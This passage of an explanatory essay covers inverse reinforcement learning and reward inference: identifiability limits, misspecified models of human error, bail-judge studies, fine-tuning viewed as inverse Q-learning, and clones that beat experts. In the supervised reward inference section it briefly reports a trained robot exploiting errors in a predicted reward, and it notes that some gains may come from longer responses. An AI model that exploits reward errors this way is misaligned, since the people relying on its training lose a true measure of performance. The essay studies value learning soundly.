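The second row assumes that the doctor makes no mistakes, so it gives the same result as the clone. The last row describes a doctor who wants to harm patients but consistently does the opposite by mistake. Observing more of the doctor's decisions could not rule this out, because the last row makes the same predictions as the first for every patient. This is worse than the driver's case, where varying the toll helped. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier result to show that, whatever policy a system follows, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the policy's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible.

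Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't show which pair is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any pair that explains the doctor's decisions can be used to generate them, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the decisions alone. Suppose that program has 10,000 lines. The middle three rows of the table each need only a few more, for instance to return 1 if an action matches the doctor's and 0 otherwise, so they are close to the shortest explanations possible. The last row differs from the first by two minus signs, so those two are about equally simple.

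These results hold for any programming language in which such small operations are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the empty ones. They reason that a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so any particular verdict contains information that isn't in the behaviour. If the conjecture is wrong, simplicity might rule out the empty explanations, but it still couldn't distinguish the well-meaning doctor from the reversed one.

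Yet people work out each other's goals all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody could learn them from observed behaviour alone.

Information about how someone reaches a decision might help separate their goals from their mistakes. In one published example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call, which ends the hand. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Someone who could observe her reasoning could tell these explanations apart, since the first relies on the cards and the second on Bob's behaviour. But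 the observer would have to know which part of Alice's brain represents the cards, and could be wrong about that too.

### Assuming a particular kind of error

The most common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality. The expert usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones, with probabilities given by

*P*(*a*) ∝ e^(*βR*(*a*))

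where *β* measures how reliably the expert chooses well. If *β* is 0, the expert chooses at random. Suppose the driver takes the motorway on 90% of mornings. Then *β* times the difference in reward is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. At 99% it would be about 4.6. So a noisy driver's lapses show how strong the preference is, whereas a driver who never lapses reveals only its direction.

However, the behaviour determines only the product of *β* and the reward difference. The same choices fit a driver with *β* = 1 who values the motorway 2.2 units more than the back road, and a driver with *β* = −1 who values it 2.2 units less and usually picks the road they like less. The second combination is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, which researchers exclude by assuming that *β* is positive. This is a normative assumption rather than a finding about the driver, though few people would object to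 it.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that what an analyst can learn about an expert's rewards depends on exactly what the analyst assumes about how the expert chooses. The paper considers an expert who is still learning, such as someone discovering which films they like. If the analyst assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, the analyst can learn which choice is best, but no method can guarantee to learn how much better it is. If the person instead chooses noisily, with a known *β* and increasingly accurate estimates of the rewards, the analyst can recover the rewards up to a constant from how often the person makes each choice.

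*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows a noisy expert to be slightly mistaken about the objective. When the inferred reward is used in new environments, this mistake adds only the expert's shortfall to the usual estimation error. Within limits, assuming the wrong *β* only rescales the reward. The result doesn't cover experts who always choose the same action, because the method uses the noise to identify the reward.

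### When the analyst assumes the wrong errors

In another post from the value learning sequence, Steinhardt and Evans describe what can happen when a model of a person is *misspecified*, meaning that no version of it matches how the person behaves. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an analyst who assumes they knew this will infer that they love walking, not that they wanted coffee. A person who keeps forgetting a password may seem to enjoy resetting it. And if the analyst wrongly believes that an action was available, the person will seem to dislike that action.

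Steinhardt and Evans give an example about procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, and the analyst wants to know how much she cares about finishing it. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting only reduces the benefit. Alice waits until the last day. Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to her choices. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random noise, and after six days of waiting it gave a very high probability to her not caring about the task. The second allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to overweight immediate costs and benefits, and it never gave this a very high probability. When Alice finally did the task, the first model explained all her choices by a high level of noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started.

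Checking a model's predictions may not reveal that it has the wrong goal for a person. Suppose somebody does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but slight errors in the plan could easily do worse.

*Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, compared several kinds of irrationality in simulations. Assuming the wrong kind harmed inferences about a person's goals far more than any difference between the kinds did. In one case, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the person values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

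Small errors in the model of the person can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with all the standard models if the analyst is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future. Suppose an analyst assumes that the person values everything 2% less for each step of delay. The analyst can't rule out a reward that gives 980 points for entering a café and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later, because the two cancel out: 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0. But if the person's discount is really 1%, the same visit is worth 980 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −10. If the person's real concerns are worth only a point or two, the inferred reward could be badly wrong about them. Slight errors about how actions lead to outcomes can have similar effects.

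Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct cases in which a tiny modelling error leads to a huge error in the reward, but only by distorting the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen naturally. They then add a condition. Roughly, if changing the reward in one direction has started to make an action less popular, changing it further in that direction can't make the action popular again. Under this condition,

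expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*k*) × average mismatch between the real and assumed behaviour

where the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and *k* measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the mismatch therefore halves the bound.

Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a behavioural clone on the recordings and used it as their model of how people play. They then inferred the pad's position under a series of assumed models, ranging from a nearly perfect player to the clone. The closer the assumed model was to the clone, the more accurate the inferred position was.

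The optimistic and pessimistic results differ mainly in which rewards they allow. Hong and colleagues assume that a correct model of the person would identify a single reward, and in *Lunar Lander* only one number was unknown. Skalse and Abate allow any reward, including strange ones like the café example. The doctor's *c* is also a single unknown number, so a slightly wrong model of the doctor may do little harm. For a broader question, such as what someone wants from life, nobody knows how to write a short list of candidate rewards that is sure to include the right one.

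### Learning the mistakes from tasks with known goals

An analyst can also study an expert's mistakes on tasks where the goal is already known. In a 2019 method, Rohin Shah and others trained a model of how people turn rewards into behaviour, then worked backwards from new behaviour to the reward. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the model of the person:

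1. Collect people's behaviour on many tasks, along with the true reward for a sample of situations in each task.
2. Train a network to predict the reward of any situation from the behaviour on that task.
3. Give the network behaviour from a new task, and train a robot by trial and error to maximise the predicted reward.

The method was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it in the right place. The demonstrations, also simulated, were only gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. On a scale where 0 is the starting distance from the goal and 1 is the goal itself, the method scored 0.82 and training on the true reward scored 0.90. Behavioural cloning and two other imitation methods scored 0 or less, because copying a gesture accurately doesn't move the object.

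The comparison is unequal because the new method had 1,280 tasks with 10,000 known rewards each and the clone had none of these. In a harder test, where the demonstrations circled around the wrong place, the method scored 0.78 with the full data but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 rewards each. In situations the known rewards didn't cover, the network sometimes predicted high rewards by mistake, and the robot learned to exploit these errors.

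Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a good enough network, the method does as well as the behaviour allows. They assume that behaviour on new tasks comes from the same distribution as behaviour in training. A hospital could give its doctor simulated patients with stated penalties for each error, and learn how the doctor's decisions differ from the best ones. It would have to assume that the doctor makes the same mistakes with real patients, when more is at stake and nobody has stated the penalties. The method also doesn't work for goals that nobody knows how to score.

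### Bail judges and an algorithm

Records of what happened after each decision can help too. In American courts, bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 60%, and more of the first judge's defendants commit misconduct. The first judge may be worse at assessing risk, or may object more strongly to detaining people unnecessarily.

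Angelova and colleagues separate judges' goals from their mistakes by comparing each judge with a risk-scoring algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 (20%) commit misconduct. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If only 12 of those (15%) would commit misconduct, the judge has ranked the defendants less accurately than the algorithm. The judge's leniency can't explain the difference, because both release 80 people, and a judge who disagreed with the algorithm only about how many to release would have the same misconduct rate.

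The algorithm's 80 include some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. The city assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so the researchers could estimate this by comparing judges. If, among defendants below some risk score, judges who release 80% see a misconduct rate of 13% and judges who release 90% see one of 14%, then extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 15% for the whole group.

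The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges, who saw the algorithm's recommendation and overrode it 18% of the time. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% outperformed the algorithm, apparently by using relevant information that it lacked. In a survey, these judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

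These figures measure mistakes only if the judges are pursuing the objective set by law, which has to be assumed because behaviour alone can't establish it. A judge who knowingly accepted some extra risk to keep parents with their children would look unskilled. Angelova and colleagues found similar results across types of misconduct and groups of defendants, which makes such explanations less likely but can't rule out every private aim. The comparison also takes each judge's release rate as given, so it can show that a judge is detaining the wrong people but not that the judge is detaining too many.

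## Whether a cloned model already contains a reward

Methods that infer a reward need something that cloning doesn't, such as a model of the expert's mistakes or a set of tasks with known goals. But in *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue that a cloned language model already contains a reward. They prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of *inverse Q-learning*, a form of inverse reinforcement learning. They then extract a reward from a fine-tuned model and use it to improve the model. If that reward were the expert's objective, matching the expert's outputs would be a way to recover it.

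### From predicted tokens to a reward

A language model writes a response one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The situation *s* is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action *a* is the next token. Fine-tuning raises the probability π(*a* | *s*) that the model gives to each token of the expert's response. The proof uses three more quantities:

- *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for adding token *a* in situation *s*.
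- *V*(*s*) is the value of being in situation *s*. It is the total reward that the best policy can expect from there to the end of the response, plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied.
- *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of choosing token *a*, which is its reward plus the value of the situation it leads to.

With the bonus included, the best policy picks each token with a probability proportional to e^*Q*, instead of always picking the token with the highest *Q*. The value of a situation is *V*(*s*) = ln Σ e^*Q*(*s*, *a*), summed over all possible tokens. Dividing e^*Q* by that sum gives π = e^(*Q* − *V*), so ln π = *Q* − *V*. A language model uses the same formula to turn its scores for all possible tokens into probabilities, so Li and colleagues treat the scores as *Q*.

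Inverse Q-learning searches for the *Q* that makes the expert look as close to optimal as possible. If there is no discounting and no penalty on large rewards, it maximises the average, over the expert's responses, of

Σ [*Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁)] − *V*(*s*₀)

Each bracket is the reward for one token, so the sum is the total reward for the expert's response. *V*(*s*₀) is the total expected from the best policy on the same prompt. The expression subtracts the value of every situation once, from the prompt onwards, and the value at the end of the response is zero, so each *Q* can be paired with the value of its own situation. This gives Σ [*Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *V*(*s*ₜ)] = Σ ln π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ), the log-probability of the expert's response, which fine-tuning maximises.

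The reward follows from the definition of *Q*. Replacing *Q* in ln π = *Q* − *V* by the token's reward plus the next situation's value gives

**ln π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) = *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)**

So the log-probability of a token equals its reward plus a change in value. Over a whole response the changes add up to −*V*(*s*₀), which depends only on the prompt. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference in total log-probability therefore equals the difference in total reward.

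### Training on the recovered reward

Log-probabilities are awkward as rewards because they are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total. A 10-token response with a probability of 50% per token scores −6.9, while a 100-token response with 90% per token scores −10.5. A model that maximised this total would learn to stop early. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

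*r̂* = ln π_SFT − ln π_ref

This reward is positive for tokens that became more probable in the second half of training. In one example, changing a multiplication by 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct answer about overtime pay lowered the reward at the wrong digit and barely changed it for most other tokens.

The main experiment used four base models, each fine-tuned on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a dataset in which other language models wrote many of the responses. Each model then wrote its own responses to the same prompts and was trained to increase *r̂*. In three tests, GPT-4o compared each model after this training with the same model before it, so a score of 50% means no change. The fourth test, MT-Bench, gives a score from 1 to 10.

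| Base model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 5.74, 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 6.83, 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 5.23, 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% | 5.32, 5.54 |

The gains are consistent, but they come from a reward based on the difference between two clones, rather than the reward in the proof. The halfway point was roughly the best place to take the second clone from. When Li and colleagues used the proof's reward, ln π_SFT, alone, the win rates were between 40.3% and 50.6%, with 11 of the 12 below 50%, and all four MT-Bench scores fell below those of the fine-tuned models.

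Li and colleagues give a guarantee for such substitutes that the true reward rises by at least the gain in *r̂* minus 2*H* times the largest error in *r̂* for any token, where *H* is the maximum length of a response. This guarantee is very weak for responses of ordinary length. If *H* is 500 tokens, an error of 0.01 on even one token means that a gain of 10 in *r̂* no longer guarantees any rise in the true reward.

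### The same policy in different units

Suppose a clone makes a single decision, giving label A with probability 0.8 and label B with probability 0.2. Because no later situation follows, the reward for each label is its log-probability plus a constant. The reward for A is therefore higher than the reward for B by ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = ln 4, or about 1.39.

Even this number assumes a *temperature* of 1, where the temperature is 1/*β* from the noisy-rationality formula. With a temperature of α, the difference is α ln 4, so it is 2.77 if α is 2. If something then made A worse by 2 units, an analyst who assumed a temperature of 1 would switch to B, and one who assumed 2 would stay with A. The probabilities fit both assumptions equally well, as they do for any noisy expert.

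The implied reward also turns the expert's errors into preferences. Suppose the doctor who overlooks heart attacks without chest pain sends home 95% of the patients who have a 20% risk but no chest pain. The clone's implied reward is then ln 19, or about 2.9, higher for sending them home than for treating them, and a system that maximised it would send all of them home. The derivation also works for an untrained network. Its random weights still give every token a probability, so it "contains" a reward for which its random behaviour is optimal.

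The loss doesn't uniquely support this reading either, because *GFT* (2026) rewrites the same fine-tuning loss as ordinary reinforcement learning with a *sparse* reward, which is zero for almost everything the model could write. Both derivations are valid, but they give the same training procedure different rewards.

Li and colleagues offer a theorem as another reason to trust the recovered reward, but it doesn't cover the case in which fine-tuning is proved to be inverse Q-learning. The theorem limits the reward's error to at most 1/μ times the policy's error, where μ measures how steeply a penalty on large rewards rises and must be above zero. The proof about fine-tuning assumes no such penalty, which makes μ zero and the bound infinite.

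Adding a penalty doesn't fix this. The theorem's proof assumes that the model eventually behaves exactly like the expert, and the penalty then selects the reward with the smallest penalty. If the penalty is the squared size of the reward, that reward is zero for every token, regardless of the expert.

The equivalence is correct, but it supports only a weak version of the claim that cloning learns an objective. An analyst can derive a reward from the clone, and that reward contains the same information as the clone's probabilities.

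### How training on it can still help

Training a model to maximise its own implied reward plus the bonus for variety, at the same temperature, cannot improve it, because the model is already optimal for that objective. Any improvement must have another source, and in Li and colleagues' experiment a likely one is the subtraction of the half-trained model's log-probabilities. Suppose the half-trained model gives A a probability of 60% and the finished one gives it 80%. The reward *r̂* is ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 for A and ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 for B. Training that weighs this reward equally against staying close to the finished model raises the probability of A to 91%.

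In effect, the model continues past the expert in the direction that fine-tuning was taking it. This helps if B was an occasional mistake by the expert, but if A and B are the decisions of two competent doctors with different thresholds, it only makes the model choose the more common decision even more often.

In robotics, the model can also learn something new from acting. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) takes the reward α(ln π − ln *p*) from a clone, where π is the clone's policy and *p* gives every action the same probability. By design, the clone's predictions return to *p* in situations unlike the demonstrations. The reward is then positive for the expert's actions in familiar situations, negative for other actions there, and about zero everywhere else. A robot that has drifted away gets about zero reward until it reaches a familiar situation again,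 so it learns to return. This addresses compounding error without more expert labels, but the robot has to practise.

In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot model. They trained a small clone, took the reward from it, and let it keep learning while they averaged its actions with those of pi-0.5. The combination succeeded at least 90% of the time on five of six simulated tasks. On a physical robot, it learned a task with less than 30 minutes of practice. The reward still came entirely from the demonstrations, but practice added data about what the robot's actions led to.

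A language model gets no such information from practice, because the result of adding a token is always the old text plus that token. It also usually can't delete a bad sentence, so learning to recover from mistakes is a less obvious explanation for any gain.

### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, look for a better explanation. They mostly study *preference data*, in which people choose the better of two responses. A developer can adjust a language model directly to make the preferred responses more probable, or train a separate reward model on the same choices and use it to score new responses from the language model. The second method usually works better. This is surprising because it adds no information, since the reward model is trained only on those choices and the language model writes the new responses itself.

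Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes end at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. They prove a similar result for demonstrations. One version of a method called SPIN trains the model to prefer the expert's responses to its own, but the model's own responses don't affect the average update, so that update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning.

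They then compared the two routes on summarising online posts, using the same data, starting model and training algorithm for both. The reward-model route did better by about 10 to 12 percentage points, whether they used all of the preference data or a small fraction of it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the model's own summaries barely helped, so extra training on such summaries doesn't seem to explain the gap.

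Their explanation is that judging a summary can be simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the goal without going through a wall, whereas a policy has to pick the right direction in every square. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples. So a limited dataset can be enough for the reward model to learn a good rule for judging, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that score well under some simple rule.

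This explanation predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested that in two ways. With two-word summaries, the reward-model route gained at most about one percentage point. They also replaced people's preferences with a score for word overlap with a human-written summary. Calculating this score requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. The reward-model route gave no improvement on this task. Each test changed more than the difficulty of judging, but the explanation predicted both results.

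By the same reasoning, a doctor's yes-or-no decision leaves no gap to exploit, because a rule for scoring "treat" and "don't treat" is no simpler than a rule for choosing between them. The explanation also doesn't fit Li and colleagues' gains very well. Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward made from a policy's own log-probabilities is a *Q*-function, which already includes the value of everything that follows and is as hard to learn as the policy. On this explanation, the advantage should come from rewards learned by a separate model.

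### Learning a reward from demonstrations

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) does train a separate model. In its method, R-AIRL, a critic learns to distinguish good reasoning from bad while the language model learns to write reasoning that the critic scores highly. If only the expert's reasoning counted as good, the critic could succeed by recognising the expert's style, so the language model's own reasoning also counts as good when its final answer matches the expert's. The bad examples are the language model's other attempts and copies of the expert's reasoning with deliberate errors added.

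The tests covered three models, each on school mathematics, medical questions and a broad set of exam questions. R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations, though this counts the best of three versions of the reward in each case. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B answered 70.1% of the questions correctly after fine-tuning, 85.8% with one critic score at the end of each response, and 38.4% with a score for every token. Training on the right answers themselves gave 89.0%.

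Much of the benefit depends on comparing final answers. A smaller Qwen model got 56% of the mathematics questions right with that comparison and 31% without it, and the correlation between the critic's scores and correctness fell from 0.47 to 0.18 when the comparison was removed. So the demonstrations didn't supply a useful reward by themselves. The researchers added the assumption that reasoning is good if it reaches the expert's answer. That is sensible for school mathematics, where the expert's answer is nearly always right. With the doctor's files, it would reward any reasoning that led to the doctor's decision, even when that decision was mistaken.

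Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, avoid training a critic. Their reward is the log-probability of a whole response under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under the pretrained model. This is close to Li and colleagues' reward, but it uses an earlier model as the baseline and gives one score per response. When Zhang and colleagues tried scoring each token, they had trouble with response length.

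Mistral-7B's average over four tests was 29.96 after fine-tuning. This extra stage raised it to 32.43, while fine-tuning for longer instead reduced it to 24.22. The extra stage also used new prompts, without expert responses, so the two approaches differed in their data as well as their method.

Some of the gains may reflect longer responses. In another experiment, LLaMA3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 14.29% to 23.48%, but its length-corrected win rate fell slightly, from 19.72% to 19.20%. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues report no length-corrected figures. Length does not explain all of the improvement, because LLaMA3-8B's score on school mathematics also rose, from 47.31% to 53.22%.

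A method can outperform fine-tuning on expert responses without recovering the expert's objective. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) rewards a model for writing responses that are similar in meaning to the expert's, as measured by a separate language model. With one dataset, Qwen-7B's AlpacaEval win rate was 21.01% after fine-tuning, 26.34% after training on similarity alone, and 30.73% after both. On a coding test, with another dataset, fine-tuning scored 65%, while training on similarity scored 57% or 63%, depending on the measure of similarity. Wang and colleagues chose this reward themselves instead of inferring it from the expert's behaviour, and no expert was trying to produce text that resembled a reference answer.

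### Rewards in changed environments

Ng and Russell argued in 2000 that a reward describes a task more compactly than a policy does and is easier to apply to new conditions. The doctor's *c*, for example, was easier to apply when the blood test changed.

The best-known evidence is a 2018 study by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, who developed the method that R-AIRL builds on. They inferred rewards from demonstrations in simulated tasks, then changed the task and trained a new agent on the inferred reward. In one task they moved the wall of a maze, and in another they disabled two legs of a four-legged robot, which then had to walk differently. The inferred rewards transferred well when they depended only on the situation, such as the agent's position, and not on the action.

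The identity in Li and colleagues' proof suggests why. Suppose a driver reaches a junction where the left turn leads to work, and a clone turns left 95% of the time. The log-probability of turning left is high because that turn leads to a situation with high value. If roadworks then swap the two destinations, a reward for being at work favours turning right, but the clone's log-probability still favours turning left. The log-probability combines the reward with the old value of the next situation, and only the reward remains correct after the change.

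Ng and Russell's argument concerned changes in the consequences of an action. These don't occur for a language model, because adding a token always has the same effect, but the kind of prompt does change. Fanconi and colleagues tested their critics on unfamiliar prompts by having them choose the best of 16 responses to questions from other datasets. The critics' choices were better than random ones in every combination of training and test dataset, by up to 13 percentage points. This is good evidence that a critic can learn general signs of sound reasoning, but it doesn't show whether a critic would still work if the consequences of an action changed.

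The doctor example requires the other kind of transfer. The reward implied by the clone depends on the decision and the symptom, not on the diagnosis. Even maximising that reward perfectly would not correct the clone's mistake about chest pain once the virus is spreading.

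## Which of the expert's errors a clone copies

A clone of a doctor who overlooks heart attacks without chest pain will overlook them too. But it won't necessarily repeat the doctor's other mistakes, so a model trained only to copy an expert can be more accurate than the expert.

### Slips and habits

Suppose a doctor knows the right decision for every patient but enters the wrong one 20% of the time by chance. Among similar patients who need treatment, 80% of the labels will be "treat", so the ideal clone gives "treat" a probability of 80%. If the clone always outputs its most likely label, it correctly treats all of these patients. If it samples from its probabilities, it makes its own random errors and is right 80% of the time, like the doctor.

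Agreement with the doctor is a poor measure here of how often a clone is right. The clone that is always right agrees with the doctor on only 80% of patients, because the doctor is wrong about the other 20%. A clone that made the wrong decision for 20% of a flawless doctor's patients would have the same agreement rate.

Slips average out only if there is enough data. A clone that copied the doctor's majority decision across five similar patients would learn the wrong decision about 6% of the time, but with 25 patients the chance is below 0.1%. The slips also have to be in the minority. If the doctor made the wrong decision for 60% of some group, the most likely label for that group would be wrong no matter how many patients the files contained.

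This happens when the expert's error is a habit. For example, if a doctor sends home 95% of the patients with a 20% risk and no chest pain, a clone that outputs the most likely label sends all of them home. With *c* = 0.1, the expected loss per patient rises slightly, from 0.175 to 0.18, because the clone removes the doctor's few good decisions as if they were slips.

Whether a mistake counts as random or systematic depends on what the files record. Suppose the doctor is wrong about 5% of patients at most times but 60% in the last hour of a night shift. If the files leave out the time, these late mistakes are mixed in with many correct decisions about similar patients, and the clone doesn't copy them. If the files include the time, the clone can learn to repeat them at the end of the night, so it would agree with the doctor more often but make more mistakes.

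The same averaging also removes good decisions when the files don't contain the reason for them, such as a patient's pallor. So a clone that outputs the most likely label beats the expert if the expert's unpredictable decisions are more often mistakes than insights. Researchers have tested whether this is true of several kinds of expert.

### Psychologists and their formulas

The classic test is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using the patients' scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic, and these diagnoses served as the right answers. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from a weighted sum of 11 MMPI scores. Each formula was a clone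 because it was fitted to the psychologist's ratings, not to the diagnoses.

| | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula copying a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Formula copying the average rating | 0.33 |
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

These are correlations, not percentages of correct diagnoses. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship between the ratings and the diagnoses, and 1 would mean a perfect one. The last figure is slightly inflated because the formula was tested on the same cases it was fitted to.

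Goldberg's formulas did better than the psychologists they copied in 86% of cases, and no psychologist did much better than their own formula. When he built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

The margin is small, and an equation that Goldberg took from earlier work on judgement shows why:

psychologist's accuracy = *G* *Rₑ* *Rₛ* + *C* √(1 − *Rₑ*²) √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

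formula's accuracy = *G* *Rₑ*

- *Rₑ* is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses (0.46).
- *G* is how closely the psychologist's formula matches that best weighted sum (0.68 for the typical psychologist).
- *Rₛ* is how closely the psychologist's ratings follow the psychologist's own formula (0.77).
- *C* is how well the psychologist's departures from the formula pick up what the best weighted sum misses (0.08).

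The formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist applies the formula inconsistently, which reduces accuracy to 0.24, but the departures from it contain a little insight, which adds back about 0.05. Cloning therefore gains 0.07 by removing the inconsistency and loses about 0.05 by removing the insight.

The typical psychologist loses the most accuracy by weighting the questionnaire scores wrongly, and cloning can't fix this because the formula copies the weights. With the best possible weights, *G* would be 1 and the formula would reach 0.46, which is 0.15 higher. Inconsistency lowers accuracy by about half as much. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a simulation of them will also weight it wrongly.

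The equation also explains why cloning didn't improve the average rating. Averaging 29 people's ratings had already removed most of their individual inconsistency, so the formula had little left to remove, and it still lost the insight.

A clone is more accurate than its expert whenever *G* *Rₑ* (1 − *Rₛ*) is larger than the term containing *C*. In 1981, Colin Camerer concluded that such formulas should improve slightly on people's judgements under almost any realistic conditions. A 2008 meta-analysis of 249 judgement tasks by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth also found that the formulas did better on average. A formula can beat the person it copies even when it is too simple for the task. In an experiment that Goldberg describes, people learned to judge combinations of size, shape and colour by a rule that was not a weighted sum. One person's answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the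 correct ones, and a weighted sum that copied those answers reached 0.89.

### The predicted judge

The psychologists saw only the questionnaire. A doctor or a judge also sees the person, so a clone can lose more of their insight. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied this using the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law requires judges in bail hearings to consider only whether the defendant is likely to miss a court date. The researchers trained a model to predict from a defendant's criminal record, current charge and similar facts whether a judge would jail that defendant before trial. This "predicted judge" used no information about which defendants later missed court.

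They started with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, because their later behaviour was on record. They then used the predicted judge to choose which of these defendants to jail, starting with those it rated most likely to be jailed. The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. For the same increase in jailing, the predicted judge would have reduced missed court dates by 13.4%. It could also have matched the real judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing only 4.7 percentage points more. Overall, it achieved about half the improvement of a model trained to predict the defendants' own behaviour.

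Some of this could come from pooling many judges, as with the average of 29 psychologists. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore trained separate models on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases, and these models also outperformed the real judges. The judges had seen things that weren't in the data, such as a defendant's courtroom behaviour, but on balance this extra information seems to have misled them. The result was the same in a second dataset, from 40 large urban US counties.

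Kleinberg and colleagues warn that bail judges may care about more than the outcome the researchers measured. The data contained nothing about family circumstances, so if a judge knowingly took risks to keep parents with their children, the predicted judge would treat those decisions as noise and leave them out. It would then score better than the real judge on the measured outcome while omitting part of the judge's objective.

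The researchers had some indirect evidence against this explanation. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. If these judges had already been balancing risk against other aims as they wished, they would have had no reason to change. But they may have changed out of deference to official guidelines, so the experiment doesn't settle what they cared about.

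An expert's inconsistency is also useful when a developer trains on the outcomes of decisions instead of the decisions themselves. If judges always jailed a certain kind of defendant, the records would never show how such people behave when released. An inconsistent judge releases some of them, so the records include a few of those outcomes. Cowgill (2019) models this effect mathematically in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* and finds that algorithms can remove a human bias from historical data only if the human decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise they preserve the bias or make it worse. According to an earlier version, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a larger bias takes less noise to correct. This is presumably because the people a strong bias excludes do conspicuously well when one of them gets through by chance. The earlier version also predicts that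 algorithms will usually reduce a bias without eliminating it.

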